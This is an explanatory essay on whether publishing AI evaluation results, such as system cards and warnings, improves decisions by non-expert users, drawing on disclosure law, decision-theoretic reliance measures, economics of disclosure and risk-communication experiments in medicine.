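# How disclosing AI evaluation results affects decisions by non-expert users

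## What is disclosed, who reads it and how its effect is measured

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run others. Some of the results are disclosed, meaning they reach people who had no part in the testing. Several laws now require disclosure. Readers without training in machine learning may make better choices after seeing the results, worse choices, or the same ones, so whether disclosure helps is an empirical question.

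Suppose a clinic manager has to decide whether her doctors may use a language model to draft notes of patient visits. She has the system card (called a model card in older texts), in which the developer reports the model's tests, intended uses and known limits. She finds a high score on medical exam questions near the front, then a warning that the model sometimes invents facts, and then a long chapter on whether it could help someone build a weapon. She can buy the system, buy it only for scheduling letters, look at a competitor's, or change nothing. She is a non-expert only because she has no training in machine learning, and she may know far better than the people who wrote the card what a wrong dose in a patient's notes can do.

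### Tests, documents and readers

The exam score comes from a capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do. Testers give the model several hundred licensing-exam questions and count the right answers. The weapons chapter comes from a safety evaluation, which tests what harm the system could do or help with. For example, testers might pose as someone who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen, and biologists then judge whether the model's answers would have helped that person. The two kinds of evaluation overlap. Skill at finding holes in software is useful to a firm that wants to patch its own code but worrying to a government, so a reader can't assume that a higher score is better news.

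Evaluation results reach people in several forms, which leave out most of the detail. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a short standard text that would let people compare models and see how each might go wrong. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) observed in *Interactive Model Cards* that such documentation mainly serves people with expertise in machine learning, and that developers, who find cards laborious to write, often leave out unintended uses and results for particular subgroups. A single score or a place in a ranking is shorter still. A label condenses several results into a grade or a small panel, much like the labels on food packaging. A disclaimer is a fixed warning that appears whatever the output, such as the line under a chat box telling users that the system can make mistakes. Because this warning is true of every system on the market, it doesn't help users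 choose between them. Much of the public probably sees evaluation results only in press reports.

The same document has to serve people who make quite different decisions. A member of the public decides whether to use a system and whether to believe a given answer, often in seconds and many times a day. A deployer, meaning an organisation that picks a system and puts it to use, decides which one to use and for what task. The clinic manager, who is in this position, decides rarely, with more time, and on behalf of patients who will never see the card. Policymakers decide whether to restrict a kind of system, fund work on it or require something of its makers. An average score on exam questions might be of some use to the manager, but it is almost no help to a patient wondering about one particular answer, and a legislator worried about pathogens would want a different chapter.

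### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use that cover, among other things, intended purpose, accuracy, robustness and limitations (European Commission, *Article 13*). An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the EU has a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Companies that sign it report their safety evaluations of the most capable models to the Commission's AI Office, and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce serious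 risks. In the United States, the duties come from the states. California's SB 53 requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report giving, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. New York's RAISE Act requires the same report (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Both states accept a system card as the report and allow redactions for trade secrets and security. They also require large developers to send a state office confidential summaries of the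 risks from their own internal use of a model. Up to late November 2026, attempts to override such state laws had come from the executive branch, and none was a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Very little of this would answer the clinic manager's question. Both American laws define "catastrophic risk" as the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident involving weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. How often a model misstates a dose is well outside that definition. The European instructions come closer to what she needs, but they apply only if her system counts as high-risk, and not before the end of 2027.

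The laws also aim at different effects, one on what people believe and the other on what they do. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that public trust in the technology "would significantly benefit" from information about frontier capabilities. Article 13, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, is meant to enable deployers to interpret a system's output "and use it appropriately". A disclosure could achieve either effect without the other.

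Some AI "transparency" rules cover notices that tell people an AI is involved, but not how well it performs. Article 50 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), comes with a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. New York already requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are talking to a bot, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A "made by AI" label is equally true of a system that is right 99 times in 100 and one that is right half the time. Experiments on such notices are therefore weak evidence about the effects of disclosing evaluation results, even when both kinds of study call what they test "AI disclosure".

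### Four outcomes that can come apart

Researchers can judge whether a disclosure worked by four measures. Trust in the system is how strongly a user believes the AI will perform well, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Trust in the source is how strongly the user believes whoever published the information. Reliance is whether the user actually follows the AI's advice or hands it the task. Decision quality is how good the user's choices are by an outside standard, such as correct answers or money earned.

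Trust, reliance and decision quality are easy to confuse. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews measured "trust" as the rate at which people accepted the AI's verdict. This measure counts people who distrust the AI but follow it anyway as trusting it, and a tired person with no better idea might well do that. A rising acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the accepted verdicts were correct.

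An accurate warning about an AI can lead a user to make worse decisions. Suppose a user faces 100 questions, of which the AI gets 80 right and she, working alone, gets 65. She can't tell from the questions where the AI is weak, so without further information her best plan is to follow it every time. She then reads a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, which worries her enough that she ignores it on half the questions, picked more or less at random. She can now expect 40 right answers from the AI's half and 32.5 from her own, for a total of 72.5, which is 7.5 fewer than if she had always followed the AI.

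Suppose the warning had instead named 20 questions on which the AI gets only 6 right. The AI then gets 74 of the other 80 right. She follows it on those 80 and answers the named 20 herself, getting 13 right at her usual rate of 65 percent, for a total of 87.

| What the user does | Questions left to the AI | Correct answers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything herself | 0 | 65 |
| Follows the AI throughout | 100 | 80 |
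| Ignores the AI on a random half | 50 | 72.5 |
| Ignores the AI on a random 20 | 80 | 77 |
| Ignores the AI on the 20 named questions | 80 | 87 |

The last two rows have identical reliance but differ by ten correct answers. A study that recorded only how often people followed the AI would find no difference between them. Questionnaires could be just as misleading. After either warning, the user may well rate the AI lower, because she has been told either that it makes mistakes or that it fails on 14 questions out of 20. She may also think better of the developer for admitting this. The two warnings could therefore produce the same ratings of trust in the AI and in the developer, even though they differ by 14.5 correct answers.

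The figure of 87 assumes that she still gets 65 percent right on the 20 questions the AI tends to get wrong. If those questions are hard for her too and she gets only 6 right, she gains nothing. With only the overall score of 80 percent, she also wouldn't have known which questions to answer herself.

### Comparing people with the best use of what they knew

Whether 72.5 is a poor result depends on what was possible. Many studies call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the AI's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues object that this judges people in hindsight. In the invented case, the AI still gets 6 of its 80 stronger questions wrong, and the usual scoring would count following it on those 6 as over-reliance. But over-reliance ought to mean using the AI where one would do better without it. Following the AI on all 80 questions was the right policy, since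 it is correct about 92 percent of the time and she is correct 65 percent of the time. In real studies, the same scoring seems to conflict with overall performance. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet their errors are mostly cases of accepting bad advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

Their alternative borrows from statistical decision theory and compares each person with an imaginary one who has the same information and uses it perfectly. It starts from a definition of the reliance level as a conditional probability,

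$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,],$$

the chance that the final decision $a$ matches the AI's recommendation $y^{AI}$, counting only cases where that differs from the person's own prior answer $y^{H}$. (Where the two agree there is nothing to choose.) The rational baseline is the score from the better of two blunt policies, always following the AI or never following it. The rational benchmark, $R$, is the expected score of someone who picks case by case, with correct beliefs about who is likelier to be right given everything on view. Over-reliance then means a reliance level above that ideal chooser's, and under-reliance a level below it.

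If we apply these measures loosely to the invented case, counting all 100 questions, the baseline is 80. The benchmark is also 80 for a reader who got only the general warning, because even a perfect reasoner could not use that warning to do better. Her whole loss of 7.5 comes from using the AI too little. For a reader who got the list of weak questions, the benchmark is 87. The comparison thus separates the improvement a disclosure makes possible from the improvement the reader achieves.

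It also splits the shortfall into two parts. Suppose a third reader gets the list, is alarmed by it, and stops using the AI on a random half of the questions. She scores 72.5, when 87 was achievable. Someone equally wary, who also left just 50 questions to the AI but chose them all from its strong 80, could expect 46.25 right answers from those and 32.5 from her own half, or 78.75 in total. Guo and colleagues call 78.75 the mis-reliant benchmark, meaning the best score available at the reliance level a person actually showed. The distance from 87 down to 78.75 is reliance loss, which comes from using the AI too little. The remaining 6.25 is discrimination loss, which comes from using it on the wrong questions. They express both as multiples of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark of 87, which is 7 here, so this reader has lost about twice what the list could have added.

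Guo and colleagues applied this split to data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations of the advice had failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall from the benchmark was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI and when not to. The experiment varied explanations rather than evaluation results, so it applies to disclosure only by analogy. But if readers of system cards behave similarly, a disclosure that only raises or lowers their general confidence in the AI will not achieve most of the possible improvement.

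The reanalysis of the hotel-review study found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who chose ideally when to follow it would have scored barely higher than someone who always did. With this design, almost any warning that makes people more cautious will lower their scores, however well written it is, so the result reflects the task more than the warning.

The benchmark is itself an estimate. When every question is a new piece of text, computing the ideal chooser from the recorded answers gives it something close to hindsight, which inflates $R$. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious version that groups similar cases. The method also needs an answer key and an agreed payoff. So much of the evidence comes from exam questions, hotel reviews and medical tasks in large part because the first two, and many medical tasks, have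 both. The clinic manager might have something like an answer key after a year of audited notes. A legislator who restricts a model because of a weapons evaluation will probably never have one, because if the restriction works, there is no event to count.

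## Three views of what disclosure does

People who agree on how to measure a good decision still disagree about whether publishing test results leads to one. Many economists expect buyers to choose better when they know more. Some lawyers and psychologists reply that most people skip or misuse long disclosures, so disclosures should be short and appear when readers are about to act. Others think it hardly matters whether the public reads disclosures, because auditors, officials, journalists and rival firms do, and companies behave better when they expect such readers. These positions grew out of arguments about mortgages, restaurants, hospitals and financial advice, well before AI developers began publishing system cards.

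### Fuller disclosure improves choices

Economists' best-known argument about disclosure is that information about quality will become public even if no law requires it. Suppose five firms sell software that drafts notes for clinics, and their systems get 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of notes right. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five figures but not which firm each belongs to, so they expect the average, 70 percent, from any firm that doesn't disclose its own.

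If buyers expect a score of 70 from each of five firms that haven't published their results, they underrate the firm that scored 90 by 20 points, so it publishes. Buyers then lower their expectation for the other four to 65, so the firm that scored 80 has the most to gain from publishing. It publishes too, and the process repeats down the ranking.

| Firms still silent | What buyers expect of a silent firm | What the best of them gains by publishing |
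|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 80, 70, 60, 50 | 65 | 15 |
| 70, 60, 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 60, 50 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

Every firm except the worst has a reason to publish information about its quality, so buyers can infer that a firm that publishes nothing is the worst. Dranove and Jin (2010) credit this "unravelling" result to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom in their review of the economics of disclosure, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. If the result held in practice, a law forcing firms to publish would add costs without adding information.

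The theory that sellers will disclose quality voluntarily often doesn't hold, and Dranove and Jin list the assumptions behind it. Buyers must agree on a single measure of quality, share the same tastes and value every improvement. They must also know how quality varies across the market and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Sellers must know their own quality fully, publish it for free and have no strategic reason to withhold it when a rival does.

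Some of these failures do more harm than others. If publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 7 points, the top three firms still publish, but the firm at 60 would gain only 5, so it stays silent along with the firm at 50. Buyers aren't misled, because they correctly expect an average of 55 from silent firms. Now suppose publishing is free, but half the buyers infer nothing from silence and still expect 70. If the firm at 60 stays silent, those buyers expect 70 from it and the rest expect 55. The average is 62.5, which is more than the 60 it would get by publishing. The same two firms therefore stay silent, but half their customers now expect 15 points more than they will get on average.

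People seem to be too trusting when others withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A clinic that buys one system every few years gets very little such feedback.

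Most of the other assumptions fail for AI systems too. The clinic manager cares about wrong doses, while another buyer cares about speed or tone, so no single scale ranks firms from best to worst. A developer can choose among hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) and report those on which its model does well. The manager won't notice that a test is missing if she has never heard of it. Developers don't fully know how good their own models are, since they haven't tried them on her clinic's notes. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) adds that suppliers have reason to emphasise favourable benchmarks, play down limitations and safety risks, and use complexity to hide weak points.

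People who assume that an undisclosed result is bad can be wrong. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, only 57.6 percent of inspections led to a grade being posted online, and 48 percent of the restaurants that chose not to post had earned an A.

Supporters of fuller disclosure therefore usually want a law. Fung, Weil and colleagues argue in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004) that only governments can compel companies to publish and make them all use the same measures, format and timing. Such a law would deal fairly directly with selective reporting of benchmarks. It would also create new incentives, and Dranove and Jin describe several that come with mandatory disclosure. A drug company that must publish every study of side effects might run fewer studies, and hospitals with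 public death rates may avoid the sickest patients. A developer that had to publish every weapons evaluation would have a reason to run fewer of them, unless the law also required it to run them.

Another argument for disclosure is that people who bear a risk are entitled to know about it, even if knowing doesn't change their choices. Fung and colleagues trace the idea of a public "right to know" in the United States to the 1960s, when it first applied to information in government files. Unions then demanded facts about hazards at work, and citizens' groups demanded facts about toxic risks near their homes. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) are pessimistic about most of what disclosure achieves, but they still accept this argument, calling disclosure "inherently desirable" because people deserve accurate information.

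An experiment that finds disclosure doesn't change people's choices can't disprove a right to know. But that right doesn't determine how long a document should be or who should receive it first. A patient whose doctor uses the note-drafting system could argue that its error rate should be available to her, but it's harder to argue that she should have to scroll past a chapter on weapons to find it. If the full document leaves most readers with a false picture of the system, publishing it satisfies the right only formally.

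### Long disclosure goes unread or misleads

A law can require disclosure, but people still have to read the results and use them. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider review required disclosures in lending, medical consent, contracts and constitutional rights, and conclude that these neither inform people nor improve their decisions. They summarised their case in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). Disclosures describe complicated facts in complicated language, and the people they are meant to protect are the least able to use them.

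The essay distinguishes overload, where one document contains too much, from accumulation, where there are so many documents that fixing any one of them doesn't help. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned a mortgage form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests. But at an actual closing, a borrower receives at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages. Lawmakers who add a form don't account for the attention it takes from the others. The clinic manager is in much the same position if the system card reaches her along with the contract, the privacy terms and the security paperwork.

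Disclosures that go unread are harmless apart from their cost, but those that people read may mislead them. One way this can happen is the dilution effect, in which weak information leads people to give strong information less weight. Ben-Shahar (2014) argues in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that biases in how people process information are so unpredictable that a disclosure designed to overcome one can trigger another.

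Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that decades of simplifying disclosures have achieved little. They would drop mandated disclosure rather than shorten it, without necessarily putting anything in its place. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. But they think a policy can succeed if it starts from what those people need, an approach they call targeted transparency.

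In an earlier paper, Fung and colleagues explain why some disclosure policies work by describing what they call an action cycle. A company publishes new facts, users notice them and change what they do, and the company notices this and changes its product. If any step doesn't happen, the policy fails. The steps are most reliable when the information fits into people's existing routines.

Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade at the door, understand it at once and can easily go elsewhere. Fung and colleagues report that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Disclosure of medical errors in hospitals failed, even though much more was at stake. The US Institute of Medicine had estimated that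 errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Experts found it hard to tell an error from bad luck, and few people witness errors. Patients often arrive at a hospital without having planned to, go where their insurance allows, and trust their doctor's recommendation over a report card.

A system card is more like the hospital report than the restaurant grade. Its measures need expert interpretation, and users who read it at all mostly do so at a different time from when they decide whether to believe an answer. The clinic manager, though, has a natural time to read it when she signs or renews a contract. Supporters of targeted disclosure would give her a page about errors in clinical notes at that point.

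The experiments on conflicts of interest are more worrying because an honest warning left people worse off. They are relevant to system cards because a developer that evaluates its own product also has a stake in the result. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had participants guess the value of coins in a jar, an experiment Cain details in a dissertation of the same title. "Estimators" saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined it closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, the estimators received a note in large type disclosing this conflict.

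| Average result | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no note | Adviser gains from high guesses, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Estimators who read the note moved about $2.50 further away from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the distrust they expect, and they may feel that misleading someone is fair once that person has been warned.

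The result is less clear-cut than its usual summary suggests. The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess after the note was almost exactly right. Errors grew because individual guesses scattered more widely above and below the true values. People also tended to underestimate the coins, so inflated advice partly corrected their guesses. The rise in errors easily met the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the drop in earnings just missed it (p = 0.052). Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second study with house prices, in which advisers and estimators had better information and stayed in the same pairs. Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000, and Loewenstein and colleagues report that estimators again earned less.

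Another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe shows that reliance can rise while trust falls. Advisers could win a prize by steering someone towards the worse of two lotteries. When they did so without revealing their interest, 52 percent of people followed the bad advice. When they revealed it, 81 percent did, although these people said they trusted the advice less. They felt that refusing would amount to accusing the adviser of corruption, and the effect shrank when they could choose in private. This pressure probably doesn't apply to a warning under a chat box, because a person who ignores a chatbot has nobody to offend, but it might well apply when a salesperson is sitting across from the clinic manager.

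Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosing a conflict helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. All of this work concerns an adviser's motives, whereas a system card mostly concerns a product's performance. The experiments show that a true warning can backfire, but we can't infer from them how often a warning about error rates would.

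The main objection to short disclosures is that somebody has to decide what to leave out. In the earlier case of the user with 100 questions, a single overall score would have hidden the valuable information, which was the list of 20 questions on which the AI was weak. A short label also gives companies a specific target to optimise. Fung and colleagues mention dieters who bought food labelled "low fat" that was high in calories. An AI developer could similarly raise an exam score without making clinical notes any safer. Defenders of targeted disclosure can reply that a label should state the weakness that matters for the user's decision. This works for a clinic, but is much harder for a general chatbot with thousands of uses.

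One contributor to The Regulatory Review disputes Ben-Shahar and Schneider's wholesale rejection of disclosure, pointing out that their examples of unread text include terms that company lawyers wrote to fend off lawsuits and that no disclosure law required. The contributor also asks what is wrong with Energy Star labels, fuel-economy standards and greenhouse-gas reporting. These seem like fair counterexamples to the claim that disclosure never works, though the contributor gives little evidence of how much they help.

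### Experts read, and companies behave better

A disclosure might also work without changing any customer's choice. This is the main answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in the Regulatory Review essay that reports the Maricopa figures. After Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, posted ratings of dialysis centres, patient deaths fell at the centres with bad ratings, yet the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. When a 1986 law required factories to report toxic pollution, some large companies promised cuts of up to 90 percent before the first reports appeared. Large water utilities required to disclose contaminants reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent, even though households can hardly switch to other water. Some of the improvement in dialysis could be chance, since a centre rated after an unusually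 bad year will tend to do better anyway, but chance can't explain the promises companies made before the pollution reports came out.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested this mechanism in the laboratory. Advisers saw a large grid of dots and advised people who had seen only a small corner of it on how many were filled in. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the person they advised guessed too high, and disclosure backfired as it had with the coins. The advice became more exaggerated, and the share of people who guessed correctly fell from 27.5 to 13 percent, although with this sample the drop in correct guesses could have been due to chance.

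In the next experiment, advisers could turn down the conflicting payment. When nobody would find out, 63 percent accepted it. When they had to disclose it, only 33 percent did, and the share of correct guesses rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most of those who refused the payment gave ethical reasons. The same kind of disclosure had hurt people when advisers could not avoid the conflict, but it helped them here, where advisers could refuse the payment.

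By analogy, the prospect of publishing results should lead a developer to fix the faults in an AI system that it knows how to fix. A company that expects to report how often its model misstates a dose has a reason to reduce those errors before release. If nobody knows how to stop a model from inventing facts, publication puts no useful pressure on the developer to fix that fault, and readers have to protect themselves.

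Expert intermediaries could supply much of this pressure and turn long reports into advice that other people can use. Supporters and critics of disclosure disagree about whether intermediaries need a law to do this. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that good intermediaries manage without mandates and are a better alternative to them. Fung and colleagues reply in effect that journalists, consumer groups and competitors can't force a company to hand over information it prefers to keep private. For AI, the need for a law depends on the test. Anyone with access to a released model can count the wrong doses it gives, but outsiders can't test a model before release, or learn of problems inside the company, unless the developer lets them or the law requires it. The American state laws and the European code already rely partly on expert readers, since some of the reports they call for go to officials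 and not to the public.

The main weakness of relying on intermediaries is that they have interests of their own. Dranove and Jin describe how American bond-rating agencies earn their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. A company that expects a bad rating can shop around for a better one, so competition between agencies can make ratings less accurate. Reputation doesn't always help, since a car emissions inspector may profit from being known for passing cars that should fail. AI evaluators who depend on a developer for fees or for access to its models have a similar reason to be lenient.

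One remedy is to bar firms from auditing and consulting for the same client, as US regulators did after the accounting scandal at Enron. Another is to check inspectors anonymously, as many local authorities now do with emissions inspectors. But Dranove and Jin also cite a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro in which agencies inflate their ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value. If that is right, expert intermediaries don't remove the problem of naive readers, because the intermediaries' honesty depends partly on readers being hard to fool.

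Pressure through publicity may also replace stronger measures. A further reply in The Regulatory Review calls disclosure a "fig leaf" and attributes the underlying problem to a failure to regulate markets effectively. However good the experts are, the clinic manager still has to choose a system, and someone must give her information, probably in a page or less. Relying on experts therefore doesn't settle what a short disclosure should contain.

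### Danger warnings as marketing

Critics of AI companies argue that warnings about dangerous capabilities serve as advertising. A developer that announces its model might help someone break into computer networks also implies that the model is very good with computers. A warning about future catastrophe can also draw attention away from more ordinary faults, such as errors in clinical notes.

If the critics are right, publicity loses much of its power to discipline developers. A restaurant owner embarrassed by a C in the window cleans the kitchen, but a developer with an alarming score on a hacking test might gain customers and investors from it, and so have less reason to lower the score. Similarly, Loewenstein and colleagues note that patients sometimes trust a doctor more after learning about payments from a drug company, because they take the payments as a sign of professional standing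 or the disclosure as a sign of honesty.

Developers answer that they publish such results so that governments and users can prepare, and that the warnings invite regulation and deter cautious customers. They can also argue that secrecy would look worse. Under SB 53, the largest developers can no longer keep the results secret in California, though they still choose how to word them and how widely to publicize them.

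Readers cannot tell from a system card why a developer included a warning, and an accurate warning can still help sales. It is more useful to check whether independent testers get the same result, and whether the warning leads readers to think the system is more capable and more worth buying.

### Questions that divide the views

Five questions separate these positions, and experiments or case studies can say something about each.

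1. Does added warning content raise trust while making choices worse? Supporters of fuller disclosure expect an accurate warning to help or, at worst, to change nothing. Their critics expect a long list of risks to make the developer look honest and to bury the one risk that matters.

2. Do readers use a stated score correctly? Full reports and short labels both depend on this. If people can't make good use of even one relevant number, the case for relying on expert readers becomes much stronger.

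3. Does a full report beat a summary? A full report contains everything in the summary, so a perfect reasoner could never do worse with it. Actual readers might, and Erlei and colleagues found that people in a simulated AI market used good systems too little even with full information.

4. Do organisations and officials act on results? The argument for expert readers needs deployers, regulators or rivals to do something different after reading. If they file the report and carry on, companies have little to fear from it.

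5. Does evidence from other products carry over to AI? Erlei and colleagues observe that most of the evidence on disclosure comes from goods that people can judge after using them and that are fairly simple to regulate. A restaurant's grade describes one kitchen, and most diners want the same thing from it. An AI system's error rate can change with the task and the user, and the developer may replace the model before the clinic manager has finished a year of audits.

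## Experiments on fuller risk information in medicine

The claim that more warnings can raise trust while choices get worse rests largely on experiments with vaccines and prescription drugs. Researchers added or removed a few facts about risk in messages about these products, then compared readers' reactions. The two halves of the claim come from different experiments, so one document may not produce both reactions. In vaccine studies, people trusted health authorities more after reading about a vaccine's drawbacks. In studies of drug advertising, people judged a drug's side effects to be milder when the advertisement listed more of them.

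### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

Publicising a vaccine's drawbacks may put people off it, but hiding them may reduce trust in health authorities. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this trade-off in preregistered experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 people, about half of them Danes and half Americans. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read specific facts about its good or bad features. Disclosing the bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's press release, *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, goes further than the paper's abstract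 and claims that vague messages lower acceptance.

People trusted the health authorities more but were less willing to be vaccinated, which is a sensible response to bad news from an honest source. Willingness to be vaccinated measures reliance, and a drop in it means worse decisions only if accepting the vaccine was right on the facts people were given.

An early version of the research used a fictional vaccine, and its good-news message described 70 percent efficacy and serious side effects in 1 person in 10,000. Suppose that 10,000 older people each have a 1 in 200 chance of serious illness without this vaccine. It would prevent 35 of the 50 expected illnesses and cause one serious side effect. If the two harms are about equally bad, anyone in this group who declines after reading about the side effect is making a mistake. Now suppose the chance of serious illness is 1 in 20,000, as it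 might be for healthy young people. The vaccine would then cause almost three serious side effects for each serious illness it prevented, so declining would be right (leaving aside any protection for others). The same drop in acceptance would therefore mean worse decisions in the first group and better ones in the second. Petersen calls the hesitancy that follows honest bad news "reason-based".

Telling people about a vaccine's side effects and limits doesn't always make them less willing to take it. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* covers two British experiments from early 2021. In one, with 2,097 adults, some participants read a table of results from a trial of the Moderna vaccine, which the researchers left unnamed, and a control group read nothing. The table showed that among people aged 18 to 64, 90.1 percent of those who got the vaccine had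 pain at the injection site, compared with 18.8 percent of those who got a placebo. Reading the table had no significant effect on willingness to be vaccinated, belief that the vaccines work or worry about side effects. In the other experiment, with 2,217 people, telling participants about the limits of vaccination didn't significantly reduce willingness either.

These results are compatible with those of Petersen and colleagues. The Moderna table also reported 95.5 percent efficacy in younger adults, so a frank account of that vaccine was mostly good news. A message that describes only a vaccine's bad features is probably worse news than readers expected. The British experiments also had a control group that read nothing, which the early version of the Danish and American research lacked. Without such a group, researchers can rank messages against each other but can't tell which ones changed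 people's minds.

Some of the benefit of admitting uncertainty may appear only later. Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a vaccine announcement worded with either certainty or uncertainty, then gave them conflicting information. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated both fell further among people who had read the certain version (*d* = 0.34 for each). *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At 0.34, a random person who read the certain version would show a larger drop than a random person who read the uncertain one about 60% of the time. An experiment that measures trust only once, right after reading, would miss this effect.

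Surveys give weaker support, because people often misjudge what changed their minds. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, almost 35 percent of whom said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91 percent blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61 percent blamed missing information. But when participants ranked messages by trustworthiness, a fully transparent message ranked no higher than one that gave only the benefit, expressed as a relative reduction in risk.

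### Rewriting a whole message

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) changed whole messages instead of single facts. They rewrote official British texts that argued for COVID-19 vaccination or for a new nuclear power station to follow five rules: inform rather than persuade, give benefits and harms, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings.

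The main comparison in the vaccine experiment, run in April 2021, involved 1,959 unvaccinated adults under 50. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were. The balanced text was almost twice as long. It included the number of COVID-19 cases in each arm of a typical trial, the frequency of common side effects, and a statement that nobody knew how long protection would last. The nuclear experiment had 1,034 participants and used two texts of similar length.

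| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | Persuasive text | Balanced text | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 | 0.08 |
| Producers of the vaccine text | 5.16 | 5.28 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear information | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.17 |
| Producers of the nuclear text | 4.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |

Only the differences in the nuclear experiment were statistically significant. But in both experiments, readers who started out sceptical trusted the balanced text and its producers more than the persuasive text and its producers. Most participants in the vaccine experiment already favoured the vaccines, which would explain why average trust hardly differed between the texts. The 14 percent or so with the most favourable views found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. If readers of system cards are similar, candour will mainly increase trust among people who were wary of the developer, and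 have little effect on enthusiasts.

Vaccination intentions didn't differ between the two texts. But people who read the persuasive nuclear text supported the power station more than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted the text less. Kerr and colleagues note that they don't know what participants would have decided before reading, so the persuasive text may have increased support, the balanced text may have reduced it, or both. There is also no established correct answer to whether Britain should build a nuclear power station, so participants' decisions can't be scored as right or wrong.

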